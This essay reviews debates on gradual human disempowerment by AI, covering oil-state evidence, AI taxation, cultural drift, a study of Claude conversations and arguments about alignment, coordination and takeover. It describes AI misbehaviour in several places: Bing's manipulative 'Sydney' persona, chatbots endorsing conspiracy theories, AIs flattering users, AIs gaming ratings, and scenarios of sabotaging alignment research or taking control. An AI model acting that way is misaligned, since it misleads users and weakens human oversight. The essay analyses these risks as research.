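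Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil moved from dictatorship to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 worth of oil per person a year did so at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. When Andersen and Ross raised the dividing line to $500, the difference was fivefold.

Their estimates of the effect's size are less dramatic. On a 0-to-100 democracy scale, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point if they assumed oil's influence changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed it changed in 1984. They also calculated that oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the steady oil producers after 1984. They think the effect is understated by these models, which combine dictatorships with democracies, because other studies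 find that oil has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

I find Andersen and Ross more convincing, because they can explain why the longer record shows no effect. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, also found robust evidence across the wider literature that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But this result is narrower than Drago and Laine need. It suggests that income from AI could help the Chinese government stay in power, for example, but gives little reason to expect the same income to end democracy in the United States. The case for that has to rest on how AI differs from oil, especially its ability to replace soldiers and officials, and no country has tested those differences yet.

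### Norway and Oman

Norway is the best-known example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, explains that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy with little corruption, working courts and a critical press when it discovered oil. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, counts Botswana as another success. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

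This evidence should encourage people in established democracies, but Norway has never had to do without its workers. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, so most of the money must come from elsewhere. Norway also shows that a government's sources of income are not a reliable warning sign on their own. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and Drago and Laine say we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. Norway already meets that test, yet it is one of the world's best-governed countries.

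Autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

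Oman's ruler was generous to people whose taxes he didn't need. The researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. On this account, Omanis had some leverage because they might rebel, and rulers like Oman's would lose their main reason to be generous if AI made revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine add that a government that buys off its people under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed.

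### What a vote would be worth

The simplest reply is that citizens of democracies would still have the vote. Retired people can't strike against an employer and rarely serve in an army, but politicians compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise sympathetic to the critics, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is that crucial. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, which might make voters better informed than ever.

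A vote has force only if the state acts on the result. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether soldiers, judges and civil servants obey the winner. When they do, they protect the votes of retired people as well as workers. If AIs did those jobs, that protection would depend on whose orders the AIs followed.

Kulveit worries that formal power could become ceremonial even without a crisis of this kind, as the British monarch's did. Elected ministers might keep approving laws while having little influence over what those laws do.

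British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after French revolutionaries had executed Louis XVI. The commenter who objected that British kings lost their power through bloodshed thought the parallel would be AIs violently taking over some countries and the governments of others then surrendering. Another commenter thought the monarchy had also lost its purpose. Medieval kings settled disputes between powerful lords, who could remove them, and kings lost this justification as they gained real power of their own.

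But the violent part of this history supports the critics' argument about citizens. Parliament could defeat Charles I because it could raise an army, and later kings compromised because they feared another revolt. People won much of their influence over government because they could fight, and a government with machines for soldiers would have less to fear from its citizens.

### Taxing AI and sharing the money

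Davidson argues that even if AIs earned high wages, governments could easily tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to humans. In a very rich economy, this could make everyone comfortable. Kulveit objects that the state then becomes "more load-bearing", meaning that people would depend on it for more of what they need. Davidson questions this, saying that people already rely on the state completely and that many of them would own capital and not need the payments.

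Full automation could make people who own nothing far more dependent on government payments. Suppose a family earns 60 units a year from work and receives 15 from the government. If a new government abolishes the payments, the family loses a fifth of its income. After full automation, the family might earn 1 unit and receive 99. It would be richer than before, but abolishing the payments would cost it 99% of its income, and it would have almost no work to withhold in protest.

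International competition could also discourage governments from making the payments. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice.

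Davidson's proposal would reduce this dependence. The government would use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, which wouldn't depend on the government deciding each year to pay them. The plan relies on secure property rights, because a later government could still confiscate the investments. But openly taking people's savings is usually harder than letting a benefit shrink.

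Irwin and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for raising the money, a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents for every dollar spent on tokens. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, wherever the computers were, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Companies would also have less reason to move their data centers to tax havens.

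Collecting the tax would be difficult because AI companies could report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers from outside. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, so for now the tax would require these inspections, the most intrusive of the three. A company that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the cloud companies, and catching it might require an international register of advanced chips.

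The United States and China could also try to block the tax, since they host most of the AI supply chain. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the US threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together and point to the European Union, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

Even if governments could enforce a token tax, it might raise too little. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to AI used by final consumers. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be using the AI to produce insurance. If consumers spent 5% of national income on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.5% of national income. A government that had lost labor taxes worth 20% of national income would need a rate of 400% to replace them, even if consumers didn't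 respond by buying less. Irwin and colleagues accept that a token tax would need to work with other measures, which could perhaps include a general tax on consumption. They also designed it for an economy in which humans are still the main consumers.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, but to address the worry about innovation, they suggest that it take effect only once AI companies' profits or economic growth reach transformative levels. A legislature could do both by passing the tax now and having it start automatically at that point, although the companies would then have years to lobby for its repeal.

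A successful AI tax would also make governments depend on AI for their income, much as the nationalizations of the 1970s made oil-producing governments depend on oil. Andersen and Ross suspect but can't prove that oil began to protect dictatorships then because the profits went to governments instead of foreign companies. To protect citizens as well as the budget, AI taxes would have to give people assets or legal claims that a later government couldn't easily take back. Norway's experience suggests that strong democratic controls should be in place before most of the money arrives.

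## Could AIs change what people want?

Wealth, property rights and votes help people get what they want, but they would protect people much less if AIs could change what people want. Standard economic models rarely include this possibility, because they take preferences as given and describe how people satisfy them with limited money and time. They can predict that people will buy fewer cars when cars cost more, but they don't explain why people want cars.

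Many wants come from culture, meaning the ideas, habits and values that people pick up from one another. Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* mentions the large crosses on mountaintops in the Alps. Biology explains why people like warmth and good food, but not why they carry crosses up mountains. If culture forms preferences, whoever produces most of it influences what consumers buy and what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to produce more and more of it.

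### Why ruinous ideas used to die out

The critics borrow from the theory of evolution. People copy recipes, songs and beliefs with small changes, and some versions spread further than others. A Black Forest cake that photographs well may now spread faster than one that only tastes good. But until recently, every recipe had to pass through human minds, which limited what could spread. People would not have passed on a cake recipe that was millions of words long or that killed the cook.

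Beliefs had a similar limit. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit argues that nobody holds this belief today because it destroyed the community that held it.

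Suppose each believer in a prophecy converts two people a year. A believer who lives for ten more years makes 20 converts. If the prophecy kills its believers within three months, each makes only half a convert on average, and the belief dies out. But if AIs also repeat it, to people and to one another, its spread depends much less on how long the human believers live. Kulveit compares this to a virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, and so can thrive even if it is deadly to the second species.

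The check could also weaken for ideas that don't kill anyone. A society whose members came to despise all work would once have grown poorer and weaker than its neighbors, and few others would have copied it. If work were fully automated, its factories and army would run as before. Davidson disputes much of the critics' case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but agrees that culture could go wrong in more ways once societies no longer need productive humans.

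Ideas have already begun to circulate through AIs. In May 2024 Google's AI repeated an 11-year-old Reddit joke as advice, suggesting that people add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AIs then cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023 without anyone programming it. News articles and social media posts about Sydney could become training data for later AIs, and researchers found it easy to get other companies' models to behave like it. Neither case did much to change what people wanted, but both show how an idea can pass from AIs to people and back.

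Several readers of Kulveit's essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that more than nine million Xhosa live in South Africa today, and that most of the world's ideas spread without their help. If ideas became deadly to everyone they didn't depend on, the Xhosa should be in great danger from the rest of the world's culture. Another reader answered that when ideas don't depend on a group, there is less pressure on them to be harmless to it, but no pressure to be harmful. That seems right, and it limits Kulveit's argument, because losing a check on harmful ideas doesn't mean that ruinous ones will appear or that people will accept them.

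The old check was also fairly weak. As another reader noted, toxic "immortality elixirs" stayed in use in China for centuries. Kulveit doesn't expect mass self-destruction either, and thinks a more likely danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on having AIs spread those ideas. Kulveit also lists the possibilities that people plug themselves into machines that keep them in constant bliss, or give their wealth to AIs as humanity's rightful successors. Voting would offer little protection, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

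### Five-year-olds among adults

Kulveit compares people living among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with her parents. The girl has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They sometimes use pressure or tricks, but often they only have to point out a consequence or show her something new. If her parents are Christians, she will probably believe in God. She also knows much less than they do, so a dishonest adult could easily exploit her.

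Freedom to sign contracts wouldn't keep a five-year-old safe, so the law limits what adults may do to her even if she agrees. Similarly, if AIs could easily reshape adults' preferences, a person's free choice would be weak evidence that what they chose was good for them. Kulveit suggests that people might need strong legal protection from some kinds of influence, which would be a form of paternalism.

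One commenter replied that liberal societies already restrict gambling, drugs and other things that take over people's preferences, and that people could remain free within such limits. But people would have to write these laws for themselves, unlike the laws that protect children, which adults write. They might also take advice from the AIs they wanted protection from. Kulveit's own list of dangers includes an AI-shaped culture that gradually restricts people's freedom to keep them from harm.

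The comparison also assumes that more capable AIs would be much more persuasive. Another commenter doubted this, because intelligence alone rarely changes people's minds, and expected superhuman persuasion to arrive late. A reply pointed to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who is not superhumanly persuasive but helped develop ideas that led many people to devote their careers and money to helping others. AIs as good at this as MacAskill could work on thousands of such ideas at once.

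Even older language models can influence opinions. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of an opinionated language model. They found that the model shifted the opinions in the texts. This effect is much weaker than a parent's influence over a small child, but the model didn't have to be more capable than the writers to produce it.

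Sahoo thinks cultural disempowerment would be harder to notice than the economic or political kind. People know when they have lost a job, but someone whose values have changed judges the change by the new values. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations can't be relied on to stop it. But then we couldn't infer from people's contentment that their culture serves them well, because it might instead have taught them not to mind. Telling the two apart requires another test, such as whether people still approve of a change after learning how it came about.

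### Who controls demand?

Davidson replies that AIs may supply most of the culture, but people will still control the demand for it if they have much more money than AIs. To earn money, an AI-run studio must make films that people want to watch. Davidson accepts that AI could exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he argues that people who fall for this will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will do well. Others, including later generations, will copy the people who do well. He doesn't claim that this argument is conclusive.

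This kind of learning works best when the harm is quick and easy to see, as when someone watches a friend gamble away a house. It works less well for beliefs whose harm appears decades later or affects everyone at once, because there is no healthier group to copy. Full automation could also hide the damage. Today, people who can't put down their phones may lose their jobs, but an heir whose AIs manage the family fortune could scroll all day and keep getting richer. Culture also influences whom people regard as successful.

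Kulveit answers that Davidson treats consumers' preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Influence also doesn't follow wealth. People in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that often shape right-wing discussion on US Twitter, and Kulveit thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. AIs with no money might influence wealthy people in a similar way.

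Davidson replied that people would own the AIs that produced culture, whereas readers don't own those anonymous posters. He also thought that Musk's harmful ideas had generally reduced his influence, and that an idea that left him addicted to his phone wouldn't spread. One of Kulveit's co-authors responded that human ownership is little comfort, because people already produce clickbait for money, and companies with human shareholders could compete to make the most addictive posts.

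The Twitter example partly supports both sides. Kulveit describes posters who live mainly on what they earn from their posts, so they have good reason to write whatever their readers already respond to. Demand still matters, but each post can also change what readers respond to next.

Davidson also doubts that culture would change as drastically as the critics fear, because radical changes often happen as an older generation dies, and people might live much longer in the future. A commenter answered that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, when they stop working and lose touch, and that the critics expect the same to happen to nearly everyone. Davidson came to agree that, even if people kept their wealth, culture could shift toward handing more decisions to AIs, mainly because of ordinary economic competition.

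### Could a little friendly content be enough?

Another commenter thought people might need only a small share of AI-made content to defend their interests. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked aristocratic privilege, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI could make it easy for any side to produce witty writing. Even if groups that favored human control funded 1% of the AIs producing content and their opponents funded 99%, both might produce roughly equally engaging work, and people could then choose the side they liked better.

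Whether this works depends on how quickly extra resources stop making content more engaging. Suppose its appeal, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

appeal = R / (R + K),

where R is the resources behind it and K is the amount needed to reach half the maximum. One side has 10 units and the other has 990. If K is 1, their appeal is 0.91 and 0.999, so even a mild preference for the smaller side's message could decide the matter. If K is 100, their appeal is 0.09 and 0.91, and the smaller side has little chance.

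Even in the first case, people have to come across the smaller side's work. If a platform showed posts in proportion to their number, 99 out of 100 would come from the larger side. Sahoo therefore treats control over what people see as a separate danger from control over what gets made. The commenter's argument also depends on people already preferring the pro-human message, and the other 99% of posts would be meant to change that preference.

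### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, provides the most direct large-scale evidence on how people hand their judgment to AI. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot they studied. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers took a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so. To protect users' privacy, they worked from AI-written summaries of common patterns.

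Under one definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, pressure them into giving nature less weight than they really think it deserves, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who can't navigate by the stars isn't disempowered if GPS gets them where they want to go.

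A chat rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when, for example, an AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgments, it is severe when users systematically leave moral questions to the AI, and for actions, when they hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Anthropic gives these approximate rates.

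| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

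The researchers also found signs that the harm had happened. Beliefs appeared distorted in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%, but there were no signs of distorted value judgments. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or sent angry messages. Others regretted sending romantic or family messages that Claude had written, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Users usually asked Claude what to do or whether they were right and accepted the answer, and Claude seldom pushed them in a direction of its own.

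To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This gives some support to Sahoo's worry, because the users with false beliefs apparently didn't notice a problem. It also supports Davidson, because users who sent messages they regretted did notice.

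User ratings matter because companies use human feedback to train AIs, often through a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how often Claude did so. Users apparently preferred disempowering answers, but this model neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized them.

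In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The rates are rough. In a test on 50 conversations, the AI's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but severe cases are so rare that even small errors matter. If the AI had wrongly given 1% of the 110,000 screened conversations a severe rating for beliefs, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms, roughly as many as all the severe cases it reported. The study could also have missed real harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

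### From one chat to a whole society

*Who's in Charge?* connects these conversations to society by predicting that the work of human-AI teams could drift from human values if the people in them let AIs make their value judgments. But the paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything it measured, and says it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, a worker replaced by AI may see the world accurately and act on their own values but still have no influence.

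A society's values could also shift without any single conversation looking harmful. Suppose 100 million people get honest, respectful career advice from AIs, and it leads 2% of them to choose money over public service when they would otherwise have done the opposite. Two million people would have changed course, but a study that rated each chat separately might find nothing wrong. Conversely, thousands of distorted conversations could push people in different directions and leave the wider culture much as it was.

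The study also has no comparison group. Some of the users who asked Claude whether their partner was manipulative would otherwise have asked a friend, an astrologer or an internet forum, and might have received worse advice. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would need to assign some people to use it and others not to, and follow both groups for months.

To measure a whole culture, Sahoo proposes an index that combines four measures for each country: the share of widely consumed culture that people make, the share of selection and recommendation that people do, how much people interact with one another instead of with AIs, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A sharp fall in any of them would trigger a review by regulators. Citizens' assemblies would set the standards, and companies would need permission before releasing new kinds of cultural AI, so that the public could decide before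 the technology had changed people's values.

Such an index would show whether people were losing their part in making culture, which single chats can't show. It would be less useful for judging whether the culture was good for them, because a country full of human clickbait writers would score well on production and one where people freely chose excellent AI-made music would score badly.

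## Could this happen if AIs do what their owners want?

The critics claim that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. Davidson, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, finds this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the plausible versions of the story either rely on misaligned AIs or end with a few humans in charge of everyone else. He accepts that all humans could lose power even after researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

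On that guess, someone who gave each of the other two outcomes a 10% chance would give this one a 1% chance. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that Davidson's standard was too high, because a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed and softened his wording.

The numbers also depend on how people define these outcomes. One participant in an online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about 40% to a broad category that included gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and roughly 10% to a direct AI takeover. Davidson would presumably count much of that 40% as power concentration.

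### Why leaders might keep control

Davidson expects humans to keep most of the wealth, and with it much of their influence over culture. He accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they don't need. But he asks how the same process could disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could consult truthful AI advisers, which would warn them if they were about to lose control. The leaders would have selfish reasons to listen, and only a few of them would need to agree on a response.

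The more parties an agreement has, the less likely they are all to keep it. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 77% for five parties and 0.6% for 100.

Davidson also thinks the leaders would face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year if both keep their AIs under human control and 1 a year if neither does. A government that gives up control alone gains 5 in the first year, after which its rival follows and both gain 1. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, restraint pays when

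3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. Leaders who care about next year at least half as much as this year would then keep the agreement. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be a next year in which to respond. If a one-year lead let a government win permanently, the threat of retaliation would be empty.

Duvenaud accepts that an AI truly aligned with one person might find a way out of such races. He thinks the main question is how hard it would be to coordinate, because if it were too hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In his example, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat, and the diplomats might compete to be the first to make a binding threat. A state with a weaker diplomat might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power through it. Duvenaud isn't sure whether such problems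 become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

Davidson also thinks society can leave much of this problem until later, because gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, while an AI takeover or a coup might be recognized only when it was too late to stop. People could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and respond with the help of much better AI. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether a society whose understanding of the world had already deteriorated could recognize the problem and coordinate. Even a society that recognized the problem may not do enough about it. Another participant in the debate pointed to climate change, where clear scientific warnings have not produced action on the scale of the problem. Waiting makes sense only if the warning signs appear while people still have the money, votes and bargaining power to act on them.

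Finally, he argues that partly aligned AIs would probably not stay that way. Companies would put millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. In one year, a million of them would do the equivalent of 100 million years of human thinking. AIs aligned well enough to make some progress would help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If the AIs were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

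Davidson allows for an exception where AIs care only about getting good ratings for their work, so they neither sabotage alignment research nor try hard to solve alignment. He thinks people would probably notice. He also concedes that alignment might get harder as AIs become more intelligent and their work more complex, and then even an enormous research effort could fall behind. And a solution helps only if companies use it, even when it makes their products slower or less popular.

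### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit replies that "solving alignment" can mean very different things. If it means that AIs carry out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection, Kulveit agrees that the problem goes away. But it commonly means only that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything terrible. Kulveit thinks people could still lose control to AIs like that.

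Kulveit expects governments and companies to align their AIs with the institution rather than with the person who nominally heads it. Presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time serving their organizations, in return for money, status and some power. A government's AIs might serve the state in general, with officials approving whatever the AIs proposed. If the AIs served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that.

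Davidson asks why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. He adds that a state's formal goals include protecting its people, so AIs aligned to the state should pursue that too. In a separate exchange with Kulveit, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made similar points. He thinks the people who run organizations are too shrewd to hand control of them to an AI that answers to nobody, and that shareholders who saw trouble ahead could vote to change course.

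Kulveit answered with an imaginary conversation. Someone asks a wise, honest AI for help and learns that humanity is gradually losing control and that the government needs massive reform. The AI can't advise on destabilizing the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead.

This is a good example of how an AI could tell the truth and still refuse to help, but it doesn't explain why a president or legislature with the power to change the law would be stuck. Duvenaud's account of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use comes closer to explaining this. Some officials want the AI to promote world peace and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions are muddled, and rival factions keep trying to rewrite them. The government never cooperates with other countries, and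 the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalized. Even with an honest adviser, none of these officials could fix the problem alone.

Safeguards against dictators could make gradual disempowerment more likely. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* (2026) recommends requiring several people to authorize important actions and having AIs follow the law rather than only their operators. These rules would make it harder for a president to stage a coup with obedient AIs, but also harder to correct a government AI that no longer served the public. Greenblatt anticipated this argument but expected people to ask AIs for advice before accepting such an arrangement. A legislature could reduce the danger by keeping the power to rewrite the AI's instructions through a public vote.

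### If only a few people keep control

AIs that reliably obeyed their operators could still leave most people powerless. The map of power concentration uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Today, different people often hold different kinds. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become very rich or famous. But AIs could serve as persuaders, workers, soldiers and officials, so whoever controlled enough of them could hold all four kinds of power.

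Replacing people with obedient AIs would also remove an obstacle to coups. Plotters need many people to cooperate, and each of those people has to guess whether the rest will go along. Obedient AIs would make that guessing unnecessary. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power is not by itself a permanent catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. The loss of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order is part of such an explanation.

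Power could also concentrate without a coup. Davidson finds it plausible that a small elite would let competition continue while everyone else lost influence. Duvenaud thinks that the slower such changes are, the harder it is to tell a power grab from an effort to keep up with rivals. He asks whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

Losing power to a few humans and losing it to AIs require different safeguards. Limits on presidents and executives help against losing it to a few humans, while keeping it from AIs may require giving someone enough authority to overrule them. But the distinction would make little difference to a citizen who had no say in either case. Greenblatt, who expects some humans to stay in control, says a typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

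### The price of keeping people in charge

In the same debate, a defender of the critics' argument imagined two competing teams of humans and AIs. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the first one wins, and its humans are no longer in control.

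Greenblatt replied that the second team's AI could compete just as hard and let its humans decide later how to use what it had won. Researchers call this strategy stealing, because a team with different goals copies its rival's methods. The team would also have to keep its humans alive, but Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output today, and it would cost a smaller share of a much richer economy.

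Caution would be a bigger disadvantage if alignment were still unsolved. Greenblatt imagined a careful company racing a reckless one, with the careful company equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it paused for a month to work on alignment, it would win only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work had a 50% chance of succeeding, the company would win with aligned AI one time in six. If it didn't need to pause, it would win half the time.

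A single delay reduces a group's long-run share of resources much less than permanently slower growth does. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and the careful one loses 30% of its own to a delay. If both then grow at the same rate, the careful group keeps 41% of the total indefinitely. If it instead loses nothing at the start but grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly, its share falls to 27% after 50 years and 2% after 200. Greenblatt identified this as a central disagreement, since he expected a one-time loss and thought his opponent expected a perpetual one.

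The defender who had imagined the two teams suggested that an aligned AI might also tell its owner it could build a successor that would win the race but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who expected to lose otherwise might accept. If that happened seven times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 48%. Each aligned AI in the chain would have been honest and done what its owner asked.

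Kulveit's co-author thinks powerful people might knowingly make similar deals, in which they enjoy wealth and power for a hundred years and then let their AI take over. Others would face pressure to do the same, because they couldn't influence the distant future if they lost the competition now. Agreements to stop might fail because there is no obviously fair way to divide the benefits.

Davidson objected that this story does involve misalignment, because with aligned AIs, people could hand control to systems that represented them. The co-author answered that the owners in the story face a real trade-off and choose the short term, and that a safe AI might exist but put its users at too great a disadvantage in a race. This disagreement is largely about terminology, since Davidson counts the result as misalignment, while the critics point out that a technical solution wouldn't have prevented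 it. Davidson eventually accepted the argument as one about competitive pressure to hand control to misaligned AIs, but he still doubted that this was likely to disempower everyone if the AIs didn't seek power.

### When people prefer flattery

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the threat. In his first version, AIs serve people imperfectly but don't seek power. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete, and those that give their AIs the most freedom do best. People adopt beliefs that justify their actions, for example that AIs deserve to pursue their own goals or that nothing beyond the next 20 years matters. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own purposes and give their users a tiny benefit.

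In this version, hundreds of company leaders, officials and owners would have to coordinate, and many of them distrust one another. They also lack a strong selfish reason to act, because they aren't going to die. Even their AIs can't easily verify one another's promises. A country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of a rival's AI to check it for hidden goals, but the rival would fear that the inspector was a spy.

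The second version assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Companies could build truthful AIs but choose not to, because truthful AIs might make them look bad. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and their political side, and governments prefer AIs that justify their policies. A company may not want to admit what it is selling, even internally, so its executives rely on the same flattering advice. Nobody they trust warns them about what is coming. A few people might still insist on truthful AI, but they might own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose any vote on how to use the resources of space.

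The study of Claude conversations gives this story limited support, since users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated those conversations more favorably than average. But flattery doesn't always help an AI sell. Davidson notes that AIs have to be truthful where people can check their answers, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Company employees would also want good advice for themselves. Davidson found the second version more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a large risk.

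Much depends on whether AIs' honesty carries over from answers that people can check today to warnings about the distant future. Duvenaud expects people to know that AIs are biased but still trust them more than other sources, as many do with Wikipedia on political topics. In reply to Davidson, one critic asked why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might not warn people that they were heading for a much worse future than they could have had, but he thought a failure to warn them of death was less likely.

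### The shell game

After discussing gradual disempowerment with people for about a year and a half, Kulveit noticed a pattern in their replies. When Kulveit said that people might lose their economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute income. When the concern was that the state might stop needing its citizens, they trusted democratic institutions and cultural values to restrain it. When the concern was that culture might drift away from human interests, they suggested an economic or political remedy.

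Kulveit calls this a "shell game", after the street trick in which the pea is always under a different shell. Each reply is reasonable, but each relies on an institution that is itself coming to need people less. Relying on an institution to fix the problem also puts more strain on it.

The danger is that the institutions could fail together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.8%. If they share a single cause, it could be as high as 20%. Sahoo adds in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that institutions that are all losing power may be unable to coordinate a response.

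Institutions that rely on the same AI suppliers could also fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could disrupt many businesses at once. Besides such sudden failures, dependence on the same few suppliers could spread a slow drift across many institutions.

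The shell game charge is fair against someone who expects the state to protect people when they lose their economic power, and also expects that economic power to keep the state serving them. It is less fair to Davidson, who starts from human ownership of AIs and argues that this would preserve people's influence over culture and government. He also asks why three systems that currently serve people wouldn't keep one another doing so, since they can help one another as well as do harm. To answer him, the critics have to show that ownership itself would weaken or stop giving people control.

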